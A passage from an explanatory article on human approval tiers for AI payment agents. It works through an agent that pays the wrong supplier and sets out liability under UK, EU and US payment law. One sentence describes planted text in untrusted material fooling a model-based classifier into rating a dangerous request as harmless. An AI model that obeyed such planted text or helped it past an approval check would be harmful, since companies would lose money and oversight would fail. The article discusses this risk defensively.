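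Companies should use fixed rules to assign the tiers. AWS advises against relying on a language model that has read the same untrusted material as the agent, because planted text could make it classify a dangerous request as harmless. The rules can also account for circumstances such as unusual timing or recent anomalies. AWS permits standing approval for routine operations but says it should be revocable and limited to a specific command or resource. A standing approval for every future payment to any supplier would be too broad.

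AWS also warns that reviewers who see only the proposed action may treat approval as a formality. It recommends showing them the agent's reasoning, data sources and possible consequences, with the main points highlighted. For Tarnbeck, that could include the failed VAT search, but a summary containing only "supplier matched" might not help much.

### When a low-risk step decides a high-risk payment

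Applying AWS's starting point to the Tarnbeck payment exposes a weakness in judging each action separately:

| Step | Likely treatment | Effect on the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | No approval | Supplies the amount and supplier's name |
| Find the supplier record | No approval | Determines who gets the money |
| Extract the amount | No approval | Determines how much they get |
| Match the purchase order | No approval | Makes the payment look legitimate |
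| Assign codes in a draft | One approver, or none if the company exempts drafts | Determines how the company records it |
| Add the payment to Friday's batch | Strict approval | Sends the money, once released |

The supplier search qualifies for the lowest tier because it only reads data, and the company can correct the choice until Friday. Once the payment goes out, correcting the record won't recover the money. The company would have placed its strictest check after the most important decision, on a screen that no longer shows the mistake.

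A payment's size can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the company requires a second approver for payments above £25,000, and the agent saves its wrong match for future invoices. If Tarnbeck Electrical Services charges £18,600 every quarter and nobody notices the mistake for a year, the company will send £74,400 to the wrong firm without any single payment reaching the limit. Saving the match should need its own approval because it affects every later payment.

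One remedy is to give each step the highest tier of any action that uses its result. The PCAOB similarly requires auditors to judge weak software controls partly by their effect on the checks that depend on them. But applying this tiering rule strictly would put all six steps in the top tier, since they all feed into the payment, and people would have to approve every step.

A narrower rule would raise the tier only when an important step relied on weak evidence. The agent's software could mark a supplier as "matched by name only" and attach that mark to the payment. A fixed rule could then hold only the marked payments for the fresh supplier lookup described earlier. The rule would miss errors in matches that the agent reported as exact, so the company should also check a random sample of those matches.

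### Who bears the loss in Britain and the EU

Payment law depends heavily on whether the customer authorised the payment, and approving a payment usually counts as authorising it. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it. A bank that pays the account number it received has carried out the order correctly, even if the customer supplied the wrong number. It must make reasonable efforts to recover the money but doesn't have to refund it. The EU's second Payment Services Directive contains similar rules.

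The finance manager approved the account ending 4471, so the manufacturer would have little basis for a claim against its bank. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction, even when a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it. Britain has since required payment firms to reimburse many victims of such scams, but the scheme covers only fraud against consumers, very small businesses and small charities, not an honest mistake by a manufacturer's agent.

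The manufacturer would have a better claim against Tarnbeck Electrical Systems. English law generally lets someone recover money paid by mistake, and *Kelly v Solari* (1841) established that carelessness alone doesn't defeat the claim. The recipient may have a defence if it spent the money in good faith because it believed the money was its own. The manufacturer still owes Tarnbeck Electrical Services £18,600, so it could be short by that amount until Tarnbeck Electrical Systems repays it.

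### Who bears the loss in the United States

For business transfers in the US, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code generally treats an order as the customer's if the customer authorised it or the bank verified it through a commercially reasonable security procedure. The customer normally bears the cost of its own mistake.

An exception covers some errors, including payments to the wrong recipient. The bank can bear the loss if it and the customer had agreed on a procedure for detecting such errors, only the customer followed it, and the mistake would have been revealed had the bank followed it too. A procedure that compared each payment with a separately confirmed list of invoices and account numbers might help with Tarnbeck, but one that only confirmed the manager's identity wouldn't.

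Consumers have more protection, but mainly against payments they didn't authorise. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from US bank accounts, a transfer is unauthorised if another person makes it without the consumer's authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. Someone who approved the exact payment would struggle to show that it was unauthorised. US credit card holders can dispute charges for goods that a merchant didn't deliver as agreed, but a merchant that delivered what was in the approved cart has met the agreement. British and EU consumers can cancel many online purchases within 14 days, whoever made the mistake, but the US has no general equivalent.

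### Where responsibility is unsettled

The law is less clear when a person approved only a general instruction. Suppose a consumer tells an agent to buy a suitable printer for under $200, and it buys one that doesn't work with their computer. The consumer authorised the agent to buy a printer, but arguably not that one. Regulation E generally treats a transfer as authorised if the consumer gave someone else the means to make it, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. That rule was written with people in mind, and it is unclear how a court would apply it to software or to the company running it. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for such mistakes as "murky".

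A signed Intent Mandate would help if the agent broke a precise limit. If the agent spent $260 against a $200 limit, the record would show that the purchase went beyond what the person had approved. It would be less useful in a dispute over whether a printer was "suitable". A mandate alone doesn't determine whether the bank, the merchant or the agent's provider must pay, which depends on the law and their contracts.

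The manufacturer might try to recover its loss from the company that supplied its payments agent. Whether it succeeded would depend largely on the contract, which might limit the supplier's liability or require a person to review every payment. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, would be little help even to a French manufacturer. They compensate individuals for injury and certain damage to property or data, not businesses for money sent to the wrong firm.

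The supplier would probably point to the finance manager's approval. The manufacturer could answer that the screen left out the failed VAT search, though that argument would be weaker if the invoice was attached or the contract warned that supplier matches could be wrong. Both sides would therefore need a record of what the screen showed when the manager approved the payment, and a log of only the name and time would not be enough.
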